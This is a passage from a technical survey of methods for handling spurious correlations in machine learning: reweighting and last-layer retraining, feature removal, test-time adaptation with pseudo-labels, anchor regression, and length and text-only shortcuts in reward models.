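2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on all the data, repeating each of the collected examples a chosen number of times.

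On four datasets, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. Compared with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 percentage points higher on average, while accuracy across all examples was 4.2 points lower.

With this method, the developer decides what is spurious later, when choosing how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues made these choices using worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. They found these labels essential, so someone must still define the groups beforehand.

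Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain only the network's last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction. They first train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data, then replace the last layer with a new one fitted to a much smaller dataset in which all groups are equally common. Only this smaller dataset needs group labels.

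*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that last-layer retraining assumes ordinary training already learns good features but gives them the wrong weights. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

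### What these methods assume about learning

Both methods depend on how a network learns. Just Train Twice works only if the network learns the spurious feature first, so that its early mistakes are the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Last-layer retraining works only if the network learns the reliable feature as well as the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar examine these assumptions by analyzing a small network that can use a shortcut instead of comparing two inputs.

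At first, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the true rule both grow exponentially, at a similar rate. But the shortcut starts with an advantage that increases with the square root of the number of inputs. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers to most examples, those examples produce almost no error for training to correct, so the weights on the true rule nearly stop growing.

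If λ is the share of exceptions and c is the network's confidence in the shortcut's answer, the shortcut's weight w grows at each step roughly in proportion to:

w(1 − λ − c)

If 10% of examples are exceptions, growth stops when the network is 90% confident. The network is then confidently wrong about the exceptions, and it can still learn the true rule from these errors. In simulations where it learned the rule, its neurons split into a set that followed the rule and a set that followed the shortcut.

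For a simplified version with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long the true rule takes to catch up. If its weight starts at s, the time is:

log(√g / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

With s = 0.01, the rule catches up after about 13 units of training time if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 if 1% are, and about 400 if 0.1% are. If exceptions make up 1% of the data, repeating each one ten times would raise their share to 9% and, by the same formula, reduce the time from 59 to about 13.

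The analysis supports the first stage of Just Train Twice, at least when the shortcut is the simpler feature. The result of last-layer retraining depends on how common the exceptions are. If the neurons have split into two sets, a new last layer can keep one and ignore the other, but if the shortcut has suppressed the true rule, the new layer has no useful feature to emphasize. The proof covers only a two-layer network with one shortcut, so it is only suggestive for larger networks.

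Barsbey and colleagues found that training with larger steps made networks rely less on spurious features across many datasets and types of network. This method needs no group labels during training. But in all of their tests where the spurious feature was known, it was also the simpler feature. A developer who uses this method, or Just Train Twice, without any group labels is effectively assuming that the simpler feature is the spurious one.

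### When the list of groups is missing or incomplete

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these methods depend on group labels and introduced a new method, MARLA. MARLA takes the examples whose correct label received a low probability, finds the directions in a trained network's features along which those examples vary most, and corrects the network's output only along those directions.

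First, they withheld all group labels and chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the worst class. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 71.6% |
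| MNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on three of these five datasets. On records of heart patients, it scored 67.2%, against 93.3% for ordinary training. Its original results, with settings chosen using group labels, were 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap, but much of the method's success evidently comes from the validation labels.

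Gourabathina and colleagues then gave the training methods only one attribute, such as race, and measured accuracy across all groups, including those defined by the withheld attributes. Even this incomplete information usually led to much higher accuracy than ordinary training. On CheXpert, Group DRO scored about 70% whether the known attribute was race or gender, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. Last-layer retraining scored about 64% in both cases, below the 75.8% it reached without any group labels, although its results varied widely between runs. On online comments, ordinary training scored 48.0%, while Group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7% depending on which identity was known.

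This is not guaranteed. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so with unlimited data, any model with a lower loss in every listed group must have a higher loss in the rest of the population. If the listed groups make up 90% of the population and their loss falls by 0.01, the loss in the remaining 10% must rise by at least 0.09. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a more general version for Group DRO. There is always some group whose omission either leaves ordinary training as good as Group DRO on the listed groups, or allows Group DRO to choose a model that does worse on the omitted group. For example, the groups in Waterbirds do not separate clear birds from blurred ones, and Group DRO did worse than ordinary training when some birds were blurred.

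### How removing a feature can lower accuracy

Khani and Liang study a linear model in which removing the spurious feature s seems harmless. The core features determine the label exactly, and s is a combination of them, so it adds no information. But there are fewer training examples than features, so many models fit the data perfectly, and training selects the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

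For example, suppose there are three core features and:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the model learns to predict 2z₁. With s, it can divide the weight equally and predict z₁ + s, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting the formula for s shows that this prediction equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The spurious feature has given the model a guess about two features that never varied in training, and one of the guesses is right:

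| New example | True label | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only z₂ is 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only z₃ is 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. A developer cannot predict the effect just from how s and y are related. Khani and Liang prove that even when s and y are independent in both training and test data, removing s can raise or lower the error.

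They found similar effects in a neural network that predicts lipstick in CelebA. The network received the photograph and a separate input for earrings, which the researchers then removed:

| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
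| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by one point, but the changes in individual groups ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 26. The network was trained on only 1,000 labelled photographs. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the effect of removing a feature shrank as the training data grew.

Masking identity terms in comments lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing the word "gay" and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. This loss occurs partly because some comments are toxic when they refer to one identity but not another. Masking the identity term in those comments removes relevant information that no other feature can replace.

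Khani and Liang recovered some of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that input on the results. The new model's overall accuracy was 83.2%, and it kept most of the gain for people wearing only earrings. In the linear case, however, this procedure reproduces the first model's predictions exactly, including the −2 in the table above, because the new model learns to reconstruct s from the core features. A model can therefore behave as if it had a feature that is not among its inputs.

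### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

If there are two spurious features, removing one can also increase the weight on the other. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, a model must predict a label of 2 from one core feature and two spurious ones, all equal to 1 in the single training example. It gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. *MiMu* (2025) observes that image classifiers similarly relied less on a misleading background when a watermark was also available.

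Li and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto scenes beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two cues are independent for a given type of car, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

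The table gives accuracy on test images where one or both cues are misleading, calculated from the differences that Li and colleagues report:

| Method | Cues with labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
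| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When only one cue had labels, both methods improved accuracy on images where that cue was misleading and reduced accuracy on images where the other cue was misleading. Accuracy there fell by 17 and 18 points with Group DRO and by less with last-layer retraining. Labels for one cue still improved accuracy on the hardest images, where both cues are misleading. With Group DRO, labels for both cues improved it much more.

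Just Train Twice had the same problem without any labels in training, because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore depend on when the developer stops training it. Stopping after one pass produced a final model that was more accurate than ordinary training when the background was misleading (87.8%) but less accurate when the object was misleading (82.6%). Stopping after two passes reversed this, with 71.3% accuracy when the background was misleading and 89.3% when the object was.

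Li and colleagues propose training several last layers on the same features. Each layer is trained on images in which a program has altered one kind of cue. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles, and the network weights the last layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 94.6% when only the background was misleading, 94.0% when only the object was, and 90.8% when both were. The method needs no labels for individual images, but the developer must know every kind of cue beforehand.

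### Where removal works well

Removing a cue is a good choice when it is irrelevant in every intended use and a program can change it without changing the correct label. The watermark on cartons meets both conditions for a general image classifier. After Li and colleagues added watermarks to random training images and retrained only the last layer, watermarking the test images lowered accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%.

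The developer can check such a result by adding the watermark to test images and counting how many answers change. The check should also cover other cues. Adding watermarks in training hardly affected reliance on backgrounds, with the accuracy loss from mismatched backgrounds rising from 5.2 to 5.3 points. But when Li and colleagues randomized texture instead, the network relied more on the watermark to recognize cartons.

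Removing a feature can also be worth a small loss of accuracy if people might manipulate it. Khani and Liang's comment filter classified 90.1% of comments correctly when identity terms were left in, but only 74.9% correctly regardless of which term appeared. With the terms masked, the filter scored 89.0% on both measures, because changing the term could not affect its answer.

A self-driving car that never responded to a neighbouring car's speed would pass the same kind of test, even though it could then fail to brake for a hidden pedestrian.

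## Remedies that keep unstable features and readjust them

Several methods keep unstable features and relearn how they relate to the label in each new environment. In Colored MNIST's test environment, a few labelled digits are enough to show that the correlation between colour and label has reversed, but a new hospital or region may supply only unlabelled inputs at first.

Unlabelled inputs can reveal such a reversal too. In the pooled training data, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%, the two cues agree in 67.5% of examples (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15). In the test environment they agree in only 30% (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9). A developer who knows that shape is still reliable can infer from this drop that colour's relationship to the label has changed.

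### Stable Feature Boosting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* turns this idea into a method called Stable Feature Boosting. In training, a network learns a stable and an unstable set of features from several environments. One penalty, such as IRM's, encourages the stable features to have the same relation to the label in every training environment. A second penalty discourages dependence between the two sets among examples with the same label. The developer then calibrates the predictions from the stable features. In a new environment, the method has five steps:

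1. For each unlabelled input, the stable features give a probability for each label.
2. These probabilities serve as provisional labels, usually called pseudo-labels.
3. A new classifier learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
4. A formula corrects this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
5. A second formula combines the corrected predictions with those from the stable features.

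The classifier in step 3 must not have access to the stable features. Those features already predict the provisional labels as well as possible, so a classifier with both sets could ignore the unstable ones.

For two labels, let S be the stable features and U the unstable ones. Let Ŷ be a provisional label drawn at random, so that it is 1 with the probability that S gives. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of provisional labels that are correct among examples whose true label is 0 and 1. The correction is:

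P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Errors in the provisional labels make U look less informative than it is, and the correction reverses this. The combination adds log odds, with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1 | S, U) = logit P(Y = 1 | S) + logit P(Y = 1 | U) − logit P(Y = 1)

The last term is there because both predictions already include the base rate, and adding them would count it twice.

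The method can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without any true labels. If the predictions from S are calibrated, an input with prediction p has a true label of 1 with probability p. Its provisional label is independently 1 with the same probability, so both labels are 1 with probability p². Dividing the average of p² by the average of p gives ε₁.

These formulas rest on three assumptions. S must have the same relation to the label in the new environment as in training. This fails if S is a symptom and the disease becomes rarer. S must also be at least slightly informative in the new environment, since otherwise ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 is zero. S and U must be independent given the label. If all three hold and the classifier in step 3 learns the provisional labels' probabilities correctly, then as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, the method converges on the best predictor that uses both sets of features.

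The independence assumption cannot be dropped. Suppose S and U are independent coin tosses. In one environment, the label is 1 when S and U are both 1. In another, it is 1 when S is 1 and U is 0. The unlabelled inputs and the relation between S and the label look the same in both environments, so no method could use them to determine which value of U goes with label 1.

### How a 75% feature can teach a 90% feature

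Suppose the two labels are equally common and S is right 75% of the time, so its predictions are 0.75 and 0.25. Then ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The provisional labels are right 62.5% of the time, less often than S, because the method draws them at random instead of always choosing the likelier label.

Suppose also that 90% of red digits in the new environment have label 1. The share of red digits with a provisional label of 1 is:

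0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6

The correction recovers the true figure:

(0.6 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9

When a red digit's shape favours label 0, it does so by 3 to 1, while the colour favours label 1 by 9 to 1. Together they favour label 1 by 3 to 1. If green is equally informative about label 0, the model follows colour whenever the cues conflict, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. Without the correction, red would favour label 1 by only 1.5 to 1 (0.6 to 0.4), so the model would follow shape in every conflict and its accuracy would stay at 75%.

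Learning from provisional labels takes more data than learning from true ones, because the correction magnifies random error along with the signal. The method uses the probabilities as labels, which reduces the noise. Even so, estimating how red relates to the label takes about 9 times as many unlabelled red digits as labelled ones for the same precision. If S were right only 55% of the time, it would take about 280 times as many.

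The same procedure could add a feature that was missing from the training data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from age and genetics and is then given new unlabelled records that also contain glucose levels.

### Results on artificial and real data

The first test uses artificial data in which the label influences both features. S predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. U does so 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training had 9.9% accuracy in the test environment, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%.

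In a second artificial dataset, the method still scored 88.6% even though S influences U directly, which violates the independence assumption. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* suggests that the violation may be weak in the test environment, or that a weaker assumption may be enough. Another possible explanation is that the network learned a combination of S and U that satisfies the assumption. In these data, U is a noisy copy of the label that flips whenever S is 1, so whether S and U differ depends only on the label and independent noise. A network that receives both inputs can learn this feature.

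The next table compares methods on versions of Colored MNIST with different links between colour and label. Self-training, a common alternative, updates the whole network using its own predictions as labels.

| Colour agrees with label | Ordinary training | Ordinary, then self-training | IRM | IRM, then self-training | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
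| 90% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 9.9% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

Self-training made the ordinary network worse when colour was misleading, because its provisional labels were based on colour. Self-training that started from IRM did almost as well as Stable Feature Boosting when colour was strongly linked to the label in either direction. But it lost six points when colour was uninformative, while Stable Feature Boosting stayed close to IRM.

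In the standard test environment, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, accuracy was 70.6% before adaptation and 78.0% after adaptation without the correction. Adding the correction and calibration raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure, with the combined predictions as new provisional labels, raised it to 88.7% after five rounds, although the theoretical guarantee covers only one round. Adapting with true labels gave 89.0%. The researchers chose the training settings using labelled data from the test environment, as was done for IRM's original results.

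The gains on real images are smaller. On PACS, the collection of pictures in different artistic styles, adaptation raised accuracy by between 2 and 3 points in each of the four styles. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, adaptation raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.3%, while ordinary training and IRM both scored 90.2%. Adaptation builds on stable features, so it helps little where those features do no better than ordinary ones.

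### A few labels from the new environment

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, also split a network's features into a stable and an unstable part, but use labels to relearn the unstable part. The prediction for environment e, in log odds, is:

fᵉ(x) = g(x) + Mᵉh(x)

The stable part g and the unstable features h are the same in every environment. Only the weights Mᵉ on the unstable features change, so a few labels can be enough to adjust them. Training requires several environments but no record of which attribute is unstable.

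On Colored MNIST, ten labelled examples raised the method's accuracy from 70.3% to 85.3%. IRM stayed at 60% with the same ten examples, presumably because its features no longer included colour. An ordinary network stayed below 30% because the brief retraining wasn't enough to reverse its reliance on colour.

Jiang and Veitch assume that the label influences the features and that environments differ only in how often each value of a hidden common cause occurs. When *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tested their method without labels on the second artificial dataset, where S influences the label, it scored 43.5%. On the sketches in PACS, it also did worse than ordinary training (62.1% against 65.4%). Jiang and Veitch suspect that the three other styles, which all have colour, were not varied enough for the network to separate stable from unstable features.

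Their result on Camelyon17 shows how much tuning matters. They reported 77.7% accuracy for their method without adaptation and 70.8% for ordinary training. The Stable Feature Boosting paper later reported about 90% for ordinary training with smaller steps and earlier stopping. That gain of about 19 points is much larger than the seven-point gap between the two methods.

### Changed frequencies of labels and attributes

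Colour and label are each about equally common in every Colored MNIST environment, but the frequencies of their combinations change. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, use this to extend the correction for base rates. They train a network to predict the label y and the unstable attribute z together, and then adjust its output for the new frequencies:

P_new(y, z | x) ∝ P_old(y, z | x) × P_new(y, z) / P_old(y, z)

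The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Adding up the results over the values of z gives the probability of each label.

Suppose 47.5% of the patients in the training data are men with a disease and 2.5% are men without it. An X-ray clearly shows a man but contains no evidence about the disease, so a calibrated network gives a 95% probability of disease. At a new hospital, 10% of patients are men with the disease and 40% are men without it. The adjustment multiplies 0.95 by 10/47.5 and 0.05 by 40/2.5, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of disease falls to 20%, the actual rate among men there.

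Sun and colleagues estimate the new frequencies with the EM method, using batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled inputs. They tested the approach on Colored MNIST and on CheXpert X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. They trained on data in which label and attribute were strongly correlated, then varied the correlation in the tests. When the test data had no correlation, the adjusted model did about as well as models trained to ignore the attribute. It did better than them as the correlation grew stronger in either direction.

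On other datasets, the benefit depended on how the frequencies changed. In Waterbirds, where rare combinations are much more common in the test set, the method's average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training. In CivilComments, where the most common group becomes even more common, its accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training.

This approach requires attribute labels in the training data, although it still worked in preliminary tests with up to 90% of them missing. It also assumes that inputs with the same label and attribute look the same everywhere, so a new type of X-ray machine could break it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that rules on equal treatment may forbid using an attribute such as sex.

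### Unlabelled inputs as context

A third approach trains the model to learn from unlabelled inputs. Suppose one hospital's thermometers read a degree too high. Nobody could tell this from a single reading of 38 °C, but the average of a hundred readings would probably show it. If the model receives that average as an extra input, the same rule works in every hospital. Turney described a similar strategy of subtracting the average, but here nobody has to specify which average matters.

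Gupta and colleagues train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of inputs from one environment at a time. For each input, the network predicts the label using that input and the unlabelled ones before it. In use, it can therefore adapt without any retraining. They tested this on four image collections, always in new environments:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | No earlier inputs | 25 earlier inputs | 100 earlier inputs |
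|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, characters by new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Rotated MNIST, digits at new angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, distorted photographs | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

Only the first two results are clear evidence of adaptation. On FEMNIST, seeing 25 other characters by the same writer raised accuracy by 8.5 points. On the last two datasets, most of the improvement over ordinary training appeared even without earlier inputs, so it came from how the network was trained. On Camelyon17, the comparison also overstates the method's benefit, because well-tuned ordinary training reaches about 90%.

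The network can learn about individual writers only if each training sequence comes from a single environment. When Gupta and colleagues mixed all environments within each sequence, accuracy with 100 earlier inputs fell from 87.8% to 80.9% on FEMNIST but stayed the same on Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C. They also warn that a model that adapts to its environment may "zoom in" on harmful correlations that predict well there.

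### Fixed predictors for uncertain environments

Sometimes a developer has nothing from the new environment. Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, then offers a compromise between using unstable features fully and ignoring them. It needs a variable in the training data, called an anchor, that records a source of differences, such as the hospital. If r is a linear model's prediction error and r_A is the average error in the same hospital, the method minimizes:

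E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

The first term measures errors within hospitals, and the second measures differences in average error between hospitals. With γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary squared error. A larger γ favours models whose average error is similar in every hospital.

Suppose a model with an unstable feature has a within-hospital error of 1.0 and a between-hospital error of 0.2, while a model without that feature has 1.4 and 0. The two models tie at γ = 2. Below that, the first is better (1.2 against 1.4 at γ = 1), and above it, the second is better (1.4 against 1.8 at γ = 4). In a linear system, γ = 4 protects against shifts about twice as large as those between the training hospitals. As γ approaches infinity, anchor regression gives the causal predictor under certain conditions, chiefly that the hospital affects the label only through the features. If the hospital affects the label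 directly, anchor regression still offers some protection, unlike invariant causal prediction, but it can no longer identify the causes.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) tested the idea on intensive care records by predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. A version based on decision trees reduced the squared error by around 1% on four new datasets and by around 3% at a children's hospital, the environment least like the others. The researchers consider these improvements substantial. They are small compared with the gains on Colored MNIST, but the shifts between real hospitals are less extreme.

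*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer has only a few unlabelled inputs, which makes provisional labels too noisy to learn from. The method first estimates the relation between features and label separately in each training source. It assumes that the relation in the new environment is some mixture of these, and that the few available inputs represent the environment only approximately. It then trains a model to do well under the worst combination of mixture and inputs. The paper reports substantially better results than existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. The robustness comes from training for the worst case, not from relearning how a feature relates to the label. If colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in every source, no mixture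 of the sources can represent an environment where colour agrees 10% of the time.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needed in training | Needed from the new environment | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Feature Boosting | Several environments | A batch of unlabelled inputs | Stable and unstable features are independent given the label |
| Jiang and Veitch | Several environments | About ten labelled examples | The label influences the features |
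| Sun and colleagues | Attribute labels | A batch of unlabelled inputs | Only the frequencies of labels and attributes change |
| Gupta and colleagues | Several environments | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive | The inputs reveal what has changed |
| Kim and colleagues | One or more sources | A few unlabelled inputs | The new relation is a mixture of the old ones |
| Rothenhäusler and colleagues | An anchor | Nothing | Shifts resemble those in training and are limited in size |

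### When readjustment fails

Stable Feature Boosting can fail if its stable predictor is overconfident, even if that predictor's accuracy is unchanged. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time, but the predictor always assigns 90% probability to its answer. The method will then estimate that 82% of its provisional labels are correct (0.9² + 0.1²). If 90% of red digits have label 1, their average provisional label will be 0.66, which the formula corrects only to 0.75 instead of 0.9. Red then favours label 1 by 3 to 1, while shape appears to favour its answer by 9 to 1. The combined prediction therefore follows shape whenever the two conflict, so adaptation doesn't change any of the answers.

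Recent methods try to select or repair provisional labels. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that choose each input's label by a vote among the labels of similar inputs, and others that take labels from a separate, larger model. Some methods compare each input with a typical example of each class, which works less well when some classes are much more common than others. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) favours predictions that rarely change during adaptation. In its test on bird photographs, 93.1% of confident predictions that had rarely changed were correct, compared with 70.6% of those that had often changed. This helps with unsteady predictions but may not help with a spurious feature, since a network that always relies on colour can be confidently and consistently wrong.

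A single input is rarely enough for adaptation. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that one input cannot identify its environment if the environments' inputs overlap, and that it takes more inputs to tell similar environments apart. Suppose that average readings at two hospitals differ by half a standard deviation. A guess at the hospital based on one reading is right 60% of the time. Averaging 25 readings from the same hospital raises this to 89%, and averaging 100 raises it to more than 99%. Halving the difference between the hospitals quadruples the number of readings needed for the same accuracy.

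Retraining on a small batch can also make a model much less accurate. Gupta and colleagues compared their method with TENT, which adjusts a network to make its predictions on new inputs more confident. On Camelyon17, TENT raised accuracy from 67.9% to 81.8% with 25 images and to 89.4% with 100. On Tiny ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 1.6% with 25 images and to 2.1% with 100.

Mixing environments in a batch hides the differences between them. If colour indicates one label in most of the batch and the opposite label in the rest, the readjusted model will learn the more common association and apply it to the whole batch.

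The neighbouring car is an extreme case of this problem, because the meaning of its braking can change from moment to moment. A batch of recent driving data would only give the average meaning.

Environments also change over time. If a hospital replaces its equipment the day after a model adapts, the model will interpret its unstable features as if the old equipment were still in place until it adapts again. A model that never used those features would be unaffected.

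## Cues in language models, reward models and agents

A developer must be able to separate a feature from the others before removing or readjusting it. That is manageable for a photograph with one bird and one background, but a language model can receive any text, and nobody can list every property of a request that might affect its output. Researchers therefore need a test for deciding which cues are spurious, and recent studies have used several.

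### Response length in reward models

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further by rewarding good answers. People can't score millions of answers, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to do it. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same request, with a mark on the better one. If r(A) is the score of answer A, the usual formula is:

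P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores so that the marked answers get high probabilities. Any property that the marked answers tend to share will raise an answer's score, and length is the best-known example. Someone who asks how to appeal a parking fine may need a long answer that covers the deadline and the evidence to send, but a question about the capital of Australia needs only one word.

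Suppose a reward model compares pairs of answers, and 70% of the pairs respond to requests for an explanation. The longer answer is better in 80% of those pairs. The other 30% respond to requests for a fact, and the longer answer is better in only 30% of them. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer is right 65% of the time. A uniform length penalty that exactly cancels this preference removes the influence of length, so length alone then predicts the better answer no better than chance. If the penalty depends on the request, so that the model prefers longer explanations and shorter factual answers, length alone picks the better answer 77% of the time.

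Real preference datasets differ in the same way. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined three that cover image captions and questions about images. The better answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. POVID's worse answers are correct answers with invented details added, which probably explains why the longer answer usually loses. A length penalty that suits RLHF-V would strengthen the bias towards short answers in POVID.

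These percentages don't show whether the extra length was useful content or padding, since people may also prefer a long answer because it looks thorough. A developer can test whether padding raises the score by adding sentences that repeat what is already in an answer. Deleting the deadline from the advice on parking fines also changes the length, but it should lower the score because the deadline is useful. Length combines useful content with filler, so neither "spurious" nor "reliable" describes it as a whole.

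### Text-only shortcuts in multimodal reward models

Li, Wen and colleagues were mainly interested in a broader kind of cue. A multimodal reward model receives an image as well as a request and an answer, and it should check the answer against the image. They trained one on each of the three collections, then removed the images at different stages. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the same collection:

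| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A model that never saw the images did almost as well as one that always saw them. Length explains little of this, since balancing the test pairs by length only slightly reduced accuracy without images. Another cue appears in POVID, where details unrelated to the question are a sign of a bad answer, whatever the image shows.

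Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when each model was tested on the two collections it wasn't trained on. In one test, a model trained on POVID scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

They count a cue as spurious if a model can learn it from the text alone and it fails in other collections. To correct for such cues, they train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and give more weight to the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. This raised average accuracy on the other collections from 68.1% to 78.5%. Just Train Twice also emphasizes a weaker model's mistakes, but it relies on which feature a network learns first, whereas here the developer chooses the shortcut by withholding the image.

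The second half of the criterion is essential because text alone can be good evidence. For example, an answer that contradicts itself is bad whatever the image shows. Li, Wen and colleagues also measure how much less accurate a model is on pairs where the text-only model fails than on pairs where it succeeds. This gap averaged 39.5 percentage points in new collections, which they interpret as a sign that text-only shortcuts dominate. But a model that uses text sensibly would also show a gap. Suppose the image shows which answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the model relies on the text only in the other 30%. It will be right every time when the text points to the better answer and 70% of the time when it doesn't, a gap of 30 points. The small effect of removing the images is better evidence of a shortcut.

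### Tracing errors back to a cue

Li, Wen and colleagues could withhold the image because they suspected the text. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead. They wanted to find misleading cues for models that answer questions about images, without guessing the cues beforehand. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
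2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. One question asks about the weather, and the cue is an umbrella on a sunny day.
4. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

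The resulting test, SpuriVerse, has 124 cues. On the original photographs, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of this difference arises because the researchers began with questions that a strong model had got wrong.

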